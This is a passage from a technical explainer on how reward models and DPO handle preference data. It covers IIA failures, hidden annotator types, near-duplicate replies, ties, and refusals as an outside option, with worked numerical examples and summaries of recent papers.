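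The logit model makes a similar error on the Alaskan ballots. Because Peltola was more popular than Palin, the model predicts that she would get 56% of the Begich supporters who named a second choice, but she got 36%. With the predicted share, her final lead would have been about 22,000 votes instead of 5,221. The model is even further off for Palin's supporters. It predicts that 42% of those who named a second choice would choose Begich, but 90% did.

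However, a party's popularity does affect how much support moves to it. Mollison (2023), in *Fair votes in practice*, tested two theories on nearly 1,100 Scottish council contests. The first was that each party's supporters have fixed probabilities of moving to each other party, and the second was that their second preferences match the first preferences of the whole electorate. The data fell between the two. The share moving from party i to party j was roughly a + b × v, where v is party j's share of first preferences, a and b depend on the two parties, and b lies between 0 and 1. For example, supporters of a given party were more likely to move to the Greens where the Greens were already popular, but the difference was smaller than it would be under the second theory.

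### Red buses and blue buses

The logit prediction assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available. In the example, people choose B and C in a ratio of 3 to 2 when A is available. The model predicts the same ratio after A is removed, but the actual ratio becomes 3 to 7. We make the same assumption if we use a reward model with one Bradley-Terry score per reply to predict choices among three or more replies.

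In the classic counterexample to IIA, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Commuters don't care about colour, so the two buses should be equally popular. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must also stay equally popular. Each option therefore gets a third of commuters, which means that a third of drivers have switched to a bus only because a second colour was added. In reality, we would expect half of commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

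If the company later withdraws the blue bus, the logit model errs in the other direction. If 50% of travelers had been driving and 25% had been taking each bus, the model predicts that two-thirds of the blue bus's passengers will switch to driving, when practically all of them would take the red bus.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is more plausible when no option closely resembles another and people's choices differ only through random error. It fails when some options are close substitutes, or when the people who choose a given option have lasting tastes that differ from everyone else's.

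### Grouping similar options

The nested logit model relaxes IIA by putting similar options into groups, called nests. In the example with shares of 50, 30 and 20, we could put A and C in one nest and leave B on its own. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how independent the options in a nest are. People choose between the nest and B in the ratio

(exp(r(A)/λ) + exp(r(C)/λ))^λ to exp(r(B)),

and those who choose the nest divide between A and C in the ratio exp(r(A)/λ) to exp(r(C)/λ).

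At first, 70% of people choose an option in the nest, and two-sevenths of those choose C. Removing A shrinks the sum inside the brackets to two-sevenths of its old size, so the ratio of C to B becomes 70 × (2/7)^λ to 30.

| λ | B without A | C without A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain logit) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Close to 0 | 30% | 70% |

Every row of the table fits the original shares exactly. To choose between them, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what happened when prices or the available options changed, or people's stated second choices. If 90% of A's supporters would take C, for example, λ must be quite low.

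The researcher also has to decide which options belong in each nest, and IIA still holds between options in the same nest. Conlon and Mortimer found that a model with all products in one nest, and the option of buying nothing outside it, predicted well how many people would buy nothing but understated switching to the closest substitutes.

### Letting tastes vary

Random-coefficient models, also called mixed logit, describe each option by its attributes and let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person. Each person's choices follow the logit formula, but the population's combined choices don't have to.

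To see why, suppose that 100 people fall into two groups:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (70 people) | 48 | 3 | 19 |
| Second group (30 people) | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Everyone | 50 | 30 | 20 |

If A disappears, each group divides its A supporters in proportion to its own shares. In the first group, about 41 of the 48 move to C, because C is much more popular than B there. Overall, C wins by about 62 to 38. IIA holds within each group but fails for the whole population, because most of A's supporters belong to the group that prefers C to B.

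Second choices help to fit these models because they show which attributes people value differently. Mortimer explains that tastes for an attribute must vary widely if many buyers switch between two products that share it, and probably vary little if few do. For example, one survey of new-car buyers recorded the second choices behind 53,328 purchases.

Researchers can also observe directly what people choose when an option is removed. In an experiment with 66 vending machines in Chicago office buildings, they took out six snacks, including Snickers and Doritos, for about three weeks each. Mortimer and two colleagues used such data to estimate unmeasured switching between products, assuming that buyers fall into a small number of types. Predictions were best with two or three types for the snack data and about 13 for cars. The method doesn't need a list of product attributes, which can be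 an advantage because two products may be close substitutes even if their listed attributes don't suggest it, as with Snickers and Peanut M&M's.

In theory, random-coefficient models can reproduce any transfer pattern that comes from people with consistent rankings, if the models have enough attributes. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2026) shows that, for a fixed list of options, the number of attributes generally has to be at least the number of options minus one. Many published models have fewer. In a dataset of DVD sales with four options and two attributes, the usual model couldn't closely approximate half of the possible rankings.

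Chang and colleagues describe how this could mislead a shop that sells three DVDs and must drop either the first or the second. Half of its customers want DVD 3, which is the most profitable. A quarter want DVD 1 and would otherwise buy DVD 3. The last quarter want DVD 2 and would otherwise buy nothing. The shop should drop DVD 1, since it would keep all its customers. But the model can't predict that many of DVD 1's buyers will switch to DVD 3, and it may predict that DVD 2's buyers will buy another DVD. The shop would then drop DVD 2 and lose a quarter of its customers.

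More flexible methods exist, but it is hard to check which is right without recorded second choices. Monardo (2026), in *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets*, compared a new method with a random-coefficient nested logit model on US beer sales. The two gave similar average responses to price, but the new method found more switching between similar beers. It predicted that a 10% tax on imported beer would raise domestic prices by 6.9%, compared with 1.5% for the older model.

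### Predicting the next book

Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, designed an experiment to check predicted second choices against the choices people actually made. They showed 9,265 people ten books from Amazon's bestseller lists, with covers, descriptions, reviews and basic facts such as genre and length. Each person picked the book they would buy. The researchers then removed that book and asked for another choice from the remaining nine. They randomized the order of the books and their prices, which were between $3 and $7, but kept both the same for each person's two choices.

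The researchers fitted their models using only the first choices and kept the second choices as a test. They could do this because the prices and positions were random, which let them see which books were chosen more often when another became more expensive or moved down the list.

Plain logit was the baseline. A second model let tastes vary over the listed attributes. For the other models, the researchers used existing neural networks to turn each book's text or cover into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts or images. They reduced each embedding to a few main dimensions and let tastes vary along those. They chose between versions using a standard measure that balances how well a model fits the first choices against its complexity.

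| Source of information | Reduction in second-choice error, compared with plain logit |
|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7% |
| Listed attributes | 11.7% |
| Descriptions | 17% |
| Customer reviews | 23% |

Reviews probably did best because readers mention things that a genre label leaves out, such as pace and style. Adding covers or listed attributes to the review model did not improve it further.

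The predictions for people who first chose *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help book, show what the percentages mean:

| Second choice | Actual | Plain logit | Listed attributes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35% | 14% | 22% | 27% |
| *The Art of Letting Go* (self-help) | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 11% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
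| *The Inmate* (mystery) | 9% | 15% | 13% | 12% |

Plain logit predicts that these readers would switch to the most popular books, which are mysteries. The review model puts all four in the right order but underestimates how many readers would stay with self-help. It made a similar error with *Please Tell Me*, predicting that 17% of its readers would choose *The Inmate* next, when a third did.

Every model failed to predict the second choices for one fantasy book, *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King*. More than half of the people who chose it first picked one of the other two fantasy books second, and one of those two belongs to the same series. The review model gave the two books only 22% between them and ranked three mysteries higher. Compiani and colleagues think the first choices didn't vary enough to reveal the substitutes for some books.

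The experiment covered only ten books, and nobody had to buy one, although people responded to prices and chose books that matched the genres they said they liked. The results support using text when second choices are unavailable, but suggest that asking for them is better where possible, since a single extra question provided information that modeling more than 9,000 first choices could not.

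## What reward models miss about second choices

A reward model can predict every pairwise win rate perfectly and still contain no information about where a reply's supporters would go without it. Here are two populations that rank the same three replies:

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, then B, then C | C, then B, then A |
| Population 2 | A, then C, then B | B, then C, then A |

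In both populations, for any two of the three replies, half the people prefer one and half prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore give all three the same score. But if A were unavailable, the people who rank it first would all choose B in population 1 and C in population 2. If each annotator judges only one pair, we can't tell which population the comparisons came from, however many we collect.

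We can tell the two populations apart by asking people for their favourite of A, B and C. In population 1, half pick A and half pick C. In population 2, half pick A and half pick B.

### What a favourite of three reveals

With three replies, we can work out everyone's fallbacks by combining favourites with pairwise picks. Anyone who prefers B to C either likes B best or ranks the replies A, B, C. So

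share who rank A, B, C = share who pick B over C − share who pick B from all three.

When A is removed, B's share rises from 0% to 50% in population 1 and stays at 50% in population 2. Since A is the favourite of 50% of people in each population, 100% of A's supporters would move to B in population 1 and none would in population 2. Different people can be asked for their favourite with and without A, as long as both groups are random samples of the same population.

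In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) used this identity to study larger sets of options. They assumed that people's utilities follow a normal distribution in which liking one option can be correlated with liking or disliking another. They proved that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise win rates, but only one fits how often people pick each option from every set of three.

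*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the random-coefficient logit model, in which each person puts their own weights on a reply's features. The proof that pairs aren't enough supposes that half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If the score gap between two replies is z for one half, it is −z for the other. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the average win rate is 50% for every pair, whatever the weights are.

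For example, half the annotators might score a short, a medium and a long reply at −2, 0 and 2, while the other half score them at 2, 0 and −2. Annotators would then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length. But when they choose from all three, 44% pick the short reply, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one, whereas each would get a third if nobody cared.

To show that three-way choices are enough, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and others published in 2012. With unlimited annotators, one choice from each is enough to determine how preferences vary across the population, under these conditions:

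- Each list has at least three replies.
- The features of the replies vary freely in every direction, including around the point where every feature is zero.
- The replies that a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences.
- Extreme preferences are rare enough, as they are in most common distributions.

The theorem also assumes that a reply's score is a weighted sum of known features and that errors follow the logit formula. The condition on features is hard to meet for text because features tend to occur together. Longer replies are usually more detailed, for example, so it's hard to tell whether an annotator likes the length or the detail.

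Three replies aren't always enough without such assumptions. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four. In one population, half the people rank the replies A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If people rank only two or three of the replies, both populations produce the same rankings. The populations differ only in what A's supporters would choose if both A and B were unavailable, which is C in the first and D in the second.

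Li and colleagues adapt a proof from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) to show that if there are k types of people, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer replies can fit more than one mixture of types. This needn't be common. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that with two types and at least four replies, the rankings fit only one mixture of Plackett-Luce models in almost every case.

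Knowing how tastes are correlated may not improve predictions much. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others that person would prefer. On simulated data with equal average utilities and correlated tastes, models trained on pairs were right about 50% of the time, while a model trained on people's favourites from sets of three was right 67% or 79% of the time, depending on the correlations. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, the gain over plain logit was small or zero, at best 68% against 66% on one of the sushi datasets. People in these datasets mostly agreed about which options were better, so there was less for the correlations to explain.

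### Finding the hidden types

A developer with suitable data still needs to sort annotators into unlabelled types. Chidambaram and colleagues adapted DPO to do this with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing each annotator's type and refitting the model of each type.

Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the policy, one for each supposed type of annotator. For each annotator, it multiplies a type's estimated share of the population by the probabilities that the type's copy gives to the annotator's picks. For example, if two types are equally common, their shares cancel out and only the picks matter. If one copy gives an annotator's three picks probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.504. If the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.12. The annotator then belongs to the first type with probability 0.504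 / (0.504 + 0.12), or 81%. Next, the method retrains each copy on everyone's picks, weighted by these probabilities, and updates the shares. It repeats both steps until it has a separate policy for each type.

The researchers tested this on phrases that describe personality traits. They simulated three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes, and each simulated person made a single choice. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each personality:

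| Method | First of the opposed pair | Second of the opposed pair | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, one policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Choices from three options helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, because their preferences cancel out in pairwise data. But accuracy was slightly lower for the third personality, and all the results for the opposed pair were far below what the method could achieve if it were given the types. A choice from three also contains more information than a choice from two, which might account for part of the gain even without hidden types.

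Developers may not need three-way choices if they record who made each pick. In population 1, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, while in population 2, everyone who picks A over B picks C over B. Linking two picks from each annotator would be enough to distinguish the populations. But Chidambaram and colleagues show that learning one person's weights from pairs alone requires at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features, which could mean thousands. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with plenty of data may struggle to get repeated comparisons from any one user.

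In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used national polling data to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions in pairs. EM-DPO predicted choices only very slightly better than ordinary DPO, with average accuracy across the four countries of 73.5% compared with 73.0%, though it produced larger score gaps in the right direction.

Li and colleagues instead lengthen developers' existing rankings. They generate extra replies from the untrained base model, place them all below the replies that annotators ranked, and fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. Across two datasets, this improved the sorting of rankings into types by 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% on average, compared with a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. But annotators never saw the extra replies, so adding them provides no new evidence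 about anyone's second choices. The method depends on the assumption that everyone would rank the extra replies last. In a check with reward models, 81% of the extra replies did score below the existing ones.

Hidden types may also matter when the judge is an AI model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that no single ordering could explain language models' inconsistent picks between the same options. A mixture of several consistent orderings predicted the picks better.

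### Longer lists and near-copies

Asking annotators to choose from longer lists can make the learned scores worse if the reward model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A logit model has this property, so when an option is removed, the model divides that option's support among the others in proportion to their popularity. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains how longer lists can then reverse the order of two kinds of reply.

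Suppose 60% of people want an informative reply and 40% want a concise one. If they choose between one reply of each kind, the informative reply wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. Now add a second informative reply that is nearly identical to the first. The 60% split evenly between the two, so each informative reply gets 30% of the picks and the concise reply gets 40%. A logit model matches these shares by scoring the concise reply higher by

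ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

With pairs, the informative reply led by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the reward model now gives a higher score to the kind of reply that most people don't want. A small gap in scores can have a large effect on the policy. If the policy starts by giving each kind half the time and β is 0.1, training on the new scores makes it give the concise kind about 95% of the time.

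The reversal happens if the majority is smaller than the average share of the list that its favourite kind takes up, counting only lists that contain both kinds. This share depends on the policy that writes the lists. For a policy that already gives the majority's kind 80% of the time, the thresholds are:

| Replies in each list | The order reverses if the majority is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, so never |
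| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

A policy that better matches the majority therefore makes the problem worse, because it fills the lists with similar replies that split the same votes.

Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators and was told to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each training record had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each record had one concise answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This fits the argument, since the three informative answers would split 70% of the picks, getting about 23% each, while the concise one would get 30%.

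The test used one question, simulated annotators and deliberately unbalanced lists, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers report similar results for other questions.

They suggest that breaking a choice from a list into several pairwise choices might be more robust. That doesn't help in the example above if the developer counts the winner as beating every other reply on the list. Each informative reply then beats the concise one in 30% of the lists and loses to it in 40%, so the gap is still ln(4/3). A full ranking solves the problem, because the 60% who want information would rank both informative replies above the concise one, and each would then beat it in 60% of their comparisons.

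*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains policies directly on choices from larger sets, but one version of its method uses the multinomial logit model and so assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Developers who want to learn about second choices from longer lists also need a model that lets tastes differ between people. Otherwise, longer lists may do more harm than pairs.

### A third reply that nobody prefers

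Pairs aren't entirely safe either. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Average win rate, first two replies only | Average win rate, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 6 | 3 | 49.9% | 62% |
| Reply 2 | 1 | 9 | 50.1% | 55% |
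| Reply 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 34% |

The win rates count each reply as winning half the time against itself. With only replies 1 and 2, reply 2 is slightly ahead. Reply 3 is nobody's favourite, but adding it puts reply 1 ahead, because reply 1 beats it 86% of the time and reply 2 beats it only 63%. Users of the first type prefer reply 3 to reply 2.

The scores from RLHF and DPO rank replies by their average win rate against the other replies in the dataset, a rule known in voting as the Borda count. If everyone had the same utilities and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the order of two replies wouldn't depend on which other replies they were compared with. When people differ, it can, even with unlimited data.

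The lead in this example is tiny, but much larger leads can also reverse. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats red by three votes to two. But red beats green by five votes to none, while blue beats green by only three to two. If green is in the dataset, red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue wins six, so red gets the highest score.

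Red may be the right answer, since everyone ranks it first or second and the two people who dislike blue may dislike it intensely. But the result depends on how often green appears. If there are many replies of each colour and the developer compares every pair equally often, red comes out ahead when green makes up more than a fifth of the replies, and blue comes out ahead when green makes up less. The mix of replies in the dataset then determines the result, although it has nothing to do with what people want.

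Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated utilities for groups of respondents and ranked the answers under different mixes of opponents. The order could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer could change for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the comparisons from some answers to others was enough to change the order. The data were survey answers, not language model replies, and the utilities came from a model of choice, but the calculation suggests that reversals don't require unusual preferences.

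### Scores that ignore duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of a reply should hardly affect the scores, because they add opponents to a dataset but little information. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a reply similar enough to an existing one changes every existing score by as little as we like and gives the two similar replies nearly the same score. The definition assumes that the developer knows the true win rates, so a change can't be due to having more data.

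Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method fails this test. Their alternative gives each reply a weight, which is the share of all possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset. They measure closeness with embeddings and multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both replies. If someone adds a near-copy of a reply, the copy and the original split roughly the weight the original had, and the other weights barely change. They prove that this makes the method robust, as long as people's utilities are similar for similar replies.

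The researchers tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. They also used the model to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original dataset, the standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, it scored descriptions about art highest. The weighted method's scores stayed about the same. The researchers acknowledge that this shows near-copies can cause a problem, but not how common they are in real datasets.

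Weighting also doesn't determine which order is right. In the colour example, it would stop extra copies of green from changing the result, but red would win if green's weight were above a fifth and blue would win if it were below. Green's weight depends on how the developer defines the set of all possible replies.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a voting rule called the maximal lottery. It gives each reply a probability such that no rival would beat a randomly drawn reply on average, counting the margin of votes in each comparison. If one reply beats each of the others, it gets a probability of 100%, so blue wins whether or not green is available. Copies of a reply share its probability without changing the probabilities of the others. The rule needs only pairwise data, and the researchers prove that some existing training methods approximate it.

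But for the same reason, the rule can't recover fallbacks. In the two populations at the start, every comparison is a tie, so the rule permits any probabilities in both. It makes the result depend less on duplicates but adds no information about who would accept what.

### When the policy needs to know

If A becomes unavailable to everyone, leaving only B and C, a developer can use the win rate between B and C to predict how the whole population will split. Second choices matter when the policy can detect that a particular user wanted A.

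Suppose a user insists on the complete lyrics of a song, which the developer has forbidden the model to provide for copyright reasons. The model could offer a summary or a link to a licensed website. The two might be equally popular across all annotators, but the people who want complete lyrics may nearly all prefer the link. A reward model that only reflects the overall tie would often lead the policy to offer these users a summary. If the developer expects the restriction, it can fix this by asking annotators to compare the summary with the link in conversations where the user has asked for the lyrics.

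The best reply may also be beyond the model's ability, for example if a small model trains on judgements of a larger model's replies. Suppose 100 annotators choose from A, B and C, and 90 choose A. The small model can't write A, so it is limited to B and C, but only ten annotators chose either. Their tastes may be quite different from those of the other 90. Removing each annotator's first choice and asking for a second would provide the missing 90 answers.

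Choosing several replies to offer also requires knowing which ones appeal to different people. In population 1, offering A and C gives everyone their favourite, while offering A and B leaves half the people with their second choice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues illustrate this with a two-item sushi menu. The logit model chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are popular with largely the same people. The model trained on people's favourites out of three chose sea urchin and tuna. People who like sea urchin tend not to like tuna, so this menu included more people's favourites.

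Knowing people's second choices can also help when one policy has to give everyone the same reply. Say people value their favourite at 10, their second choice at 6 and their last choice at 0. In population 1, giving everyone B is worth 6 to each person, while giving everyone A is worth 10 to half of them and 0 to the rest. In population 2, C is the reply worth 6 to everyone. The Bradley-Terry scores are tied in both populations, so a developer can't use them to find this reply. Knowing the second choices isn't always enough either, because if a second choice were worth only 4, A or C would have a higher average utility than B in population 1.

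Chidambaram and colleagues choose a single policy using each type's regret, which is the average score the type would get from its own best policy minus the average score it gets from the shared one. Their method trains a shared policy, gives more weight to the types with the most regret, and trains again to reduce the largest regret. Because regret is a difference between two scores for the same type, the unknown zero point cancels out, but comparing regret across types still requires their scores to have a common unit.

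The largest regret was 1.73 in the experiment with polling data, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO, and 3.44 in the experiment on personality, compared with 4.14. The researchers calculated these regrets from the policies that EM-DPO learned for each type. If EM-DPO sorts people into the wrong types, as it may well have done for the opposed personalities, a low regret doesn't mean that the shared policy serves the real groups well.

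## Ties, rejections and the line between acceptable and unacceptable

When an annotator picks one reply over another, the record is the same whether the winner was the better of two good replies or the less harmful of two dangerous ones. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know the annotator's acceptance threshold, the score below which the annotator would prefer a refusal or no reply.

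Annotators who don't pick a winner can mean different things:

| | Gap between the two replies | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Too small to notice or report | Unknown |
| Indifference | Zero | Unknown |
| Inability to compare | Undefined | Unknown |
| Both good | Unknown | Both above |
| Both bad | Unknown | Both below |

We can tell whether an annotator is indifferent between two replies or unable to compare them by slightly improving one. An indifferent annotator will pick the improved reply. An annotator who can't decide between a funny limerick and a moving one probably still can't after someone fixes a comma in the funny one. *DPO Unchained* (2025) makes a related distinction between failing to choose between two options and rejecting both.

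Ties and rejections of both replies are common. Chatbot Arena gives visitors four buttons: the left reply is better, the right one is better, tie, and both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

### Two models of ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no room for a tie. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper suggested that judges declare one when the difference they perceive is smaller than some amount α. If d is A's score minus B's, then

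P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970, Roger Davidson objected that this changes the odds of A winning rather than B, which are exp(d) in the Bradley-Terry model. Davidson kept those odds and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / T

P(tie) = 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) / T,

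where T = exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2).

The numbers α and ν set how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose α = ln 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good replies tie half the time. With the ibuprofen scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C, the models then predict:

| Pair | Gap | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
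|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal replies | 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| A and B | 1 | 47.5%, 41.5%, 10.9% | 38.7%, 47.0%, 14.3% |
| A and C | 5 | 98.0%, 1.8%, 0.2% | 85.4%, 14.0%, 0.6% |

Davidson's model predicts that one annotator in seven would call the thorough reply and the dangerous one a tie, which seems too many.

Both models depend only on the gap between the two replies' scores. A tie between two excellent replies therefore affects the scores in the same way as a tie between two dangerous ones, so ties alone cannot show where the acceptance threshold is, however many are collected.

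### Training on ties

The loss for a tied pair is the negative logarithm of the tie probability, so the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Ordinary DPO has no loss for ties, so a developer has to discard the pair or name one reply the winner. If the developer names a winner, training widens the gap between the scores of two equally good replies.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested how tied pairs affect DPO training on translation and summarization. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the policy worse at nearly every distance from its starting point. Versions of DPO built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson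 models, trained on the same clear and tied pairs, did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

The researchers also checked the score gaps on new translations. For tied pairs, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave gaps with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2, so it had learned strong but arbitrary preferences between nearly equal translations. With the Rao-Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a similar problem in video reward models, which often give tied pairs sizeable gaps when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

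Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO. They set α to 0.5, so equal replies tie 24% of the time. They trained two models on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, counting a pair as tied if GPT-4 had given both replies the same mark. GPT-4 then marked the trained models' answers out of ten on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

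| Share of ties in the data | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but ties don't explain all of its advantage. Its lead on Mistral was largest when the data contained no ties, and without ties TODO is just DPO with the same margin for every pair. Adding ties lowered Mistral's scores under both methods.

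Human votes from Chatbot Arena provide better evidence that ties contain useful information. When the share of ties in the training pairs rose from zero to 17%, TODO's accuracy in predicting held-out picks rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, however, ties lowered the accuracy of both. The differences are only a percentage point or two, so chance may explain some of them.

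Training on ties doesn't help when both replies are bad. If two replies have equal implied scores, the policy produces them in the same ratio as the starting policy did. A tie between two dangerous replies therefore preserves that ratio without making either reply rarer.

### Questions with several right answers

A reward model should also give similar scores to equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A model gets credit if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. It gets more if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct answers. For example, a model that scored "red" at 3, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0 would get the order right but miss the extra credit,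 because the two correct answers are 2 points apart while "green" is only 1 point above "brown".

Among 21 leading models in mid-2025, scores on this part ranged from 67 to 91, and the model with the best overall average scored 81. The test uses only the gaps between the scores a model gives to answers, so a model could get full marks even if those scores don't show where acceptable answers begin.

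Another approach is to let the model answer "tie". *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports that its reward model was right 73.7% of the time on pairs with a clear winner, and 65.4% when tied pairs were included and "tie" was a possible answer. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since random guessing is right half the time with two possible answers but only a third of the time with three.

### How leaderboards and developers use ties

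Chatbot Arena's rankings count a tie as both a win and a loss for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). This pulls the two models' ratings together, which makes sense if a tie means the models are equally capable.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a draw means the two models are equally good. They tried four rating systems on three sets of Arena votes, 30 to 40% of which were draws. Ignoring the draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5 to 3% on average, even though those later votes included draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw. A draw may only show that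 the question was easy enough for both models to answer.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found, by contrast, that closely matched pairs of models had more ties. Across pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the margin of victory was −0.575. Both findings can be true, because Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the question matters a great deal, while averaging over hundreds of votes removes most of the differences between questions. Tang and colleagues also didn't separate ties from "both are bad" votes, which may have different causes.

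Developers who train reward models often discard ties and rejections. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after removing ties. When the documents supplied with a question didn't contain the answer, its rule ranked a reply that declined to answer above one that tried. If both replies tried, they counted as a tie, so the developers discarded the pair even though both replies were wrong. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark a pair as "neither response is valid", but its developers excluded those pairs before training, as Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*.

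### Adding a refusal to the list

Rho and Lee propose using these rejections to supply the zero point that comparisons lack. Annotators see one or more replies and can also reject them all. Economists call this an outside option, like a shopper's option of buying nothing. It gets a score like any other option, r₀, and a person who has to choose between reply A and the outside option accepts A with probability

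P(accept A) = σ(r(A) − r₀).

If we subtract r₀ from every score, the outside option scores 0, and people accept a reply with a positive score more often than not.

Suppose annotators can also choose a refusal that tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and its score is −1 on the scale we have been using for the ibuprofen replies:

| | A | B | C | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
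| Score minus the refusal's | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
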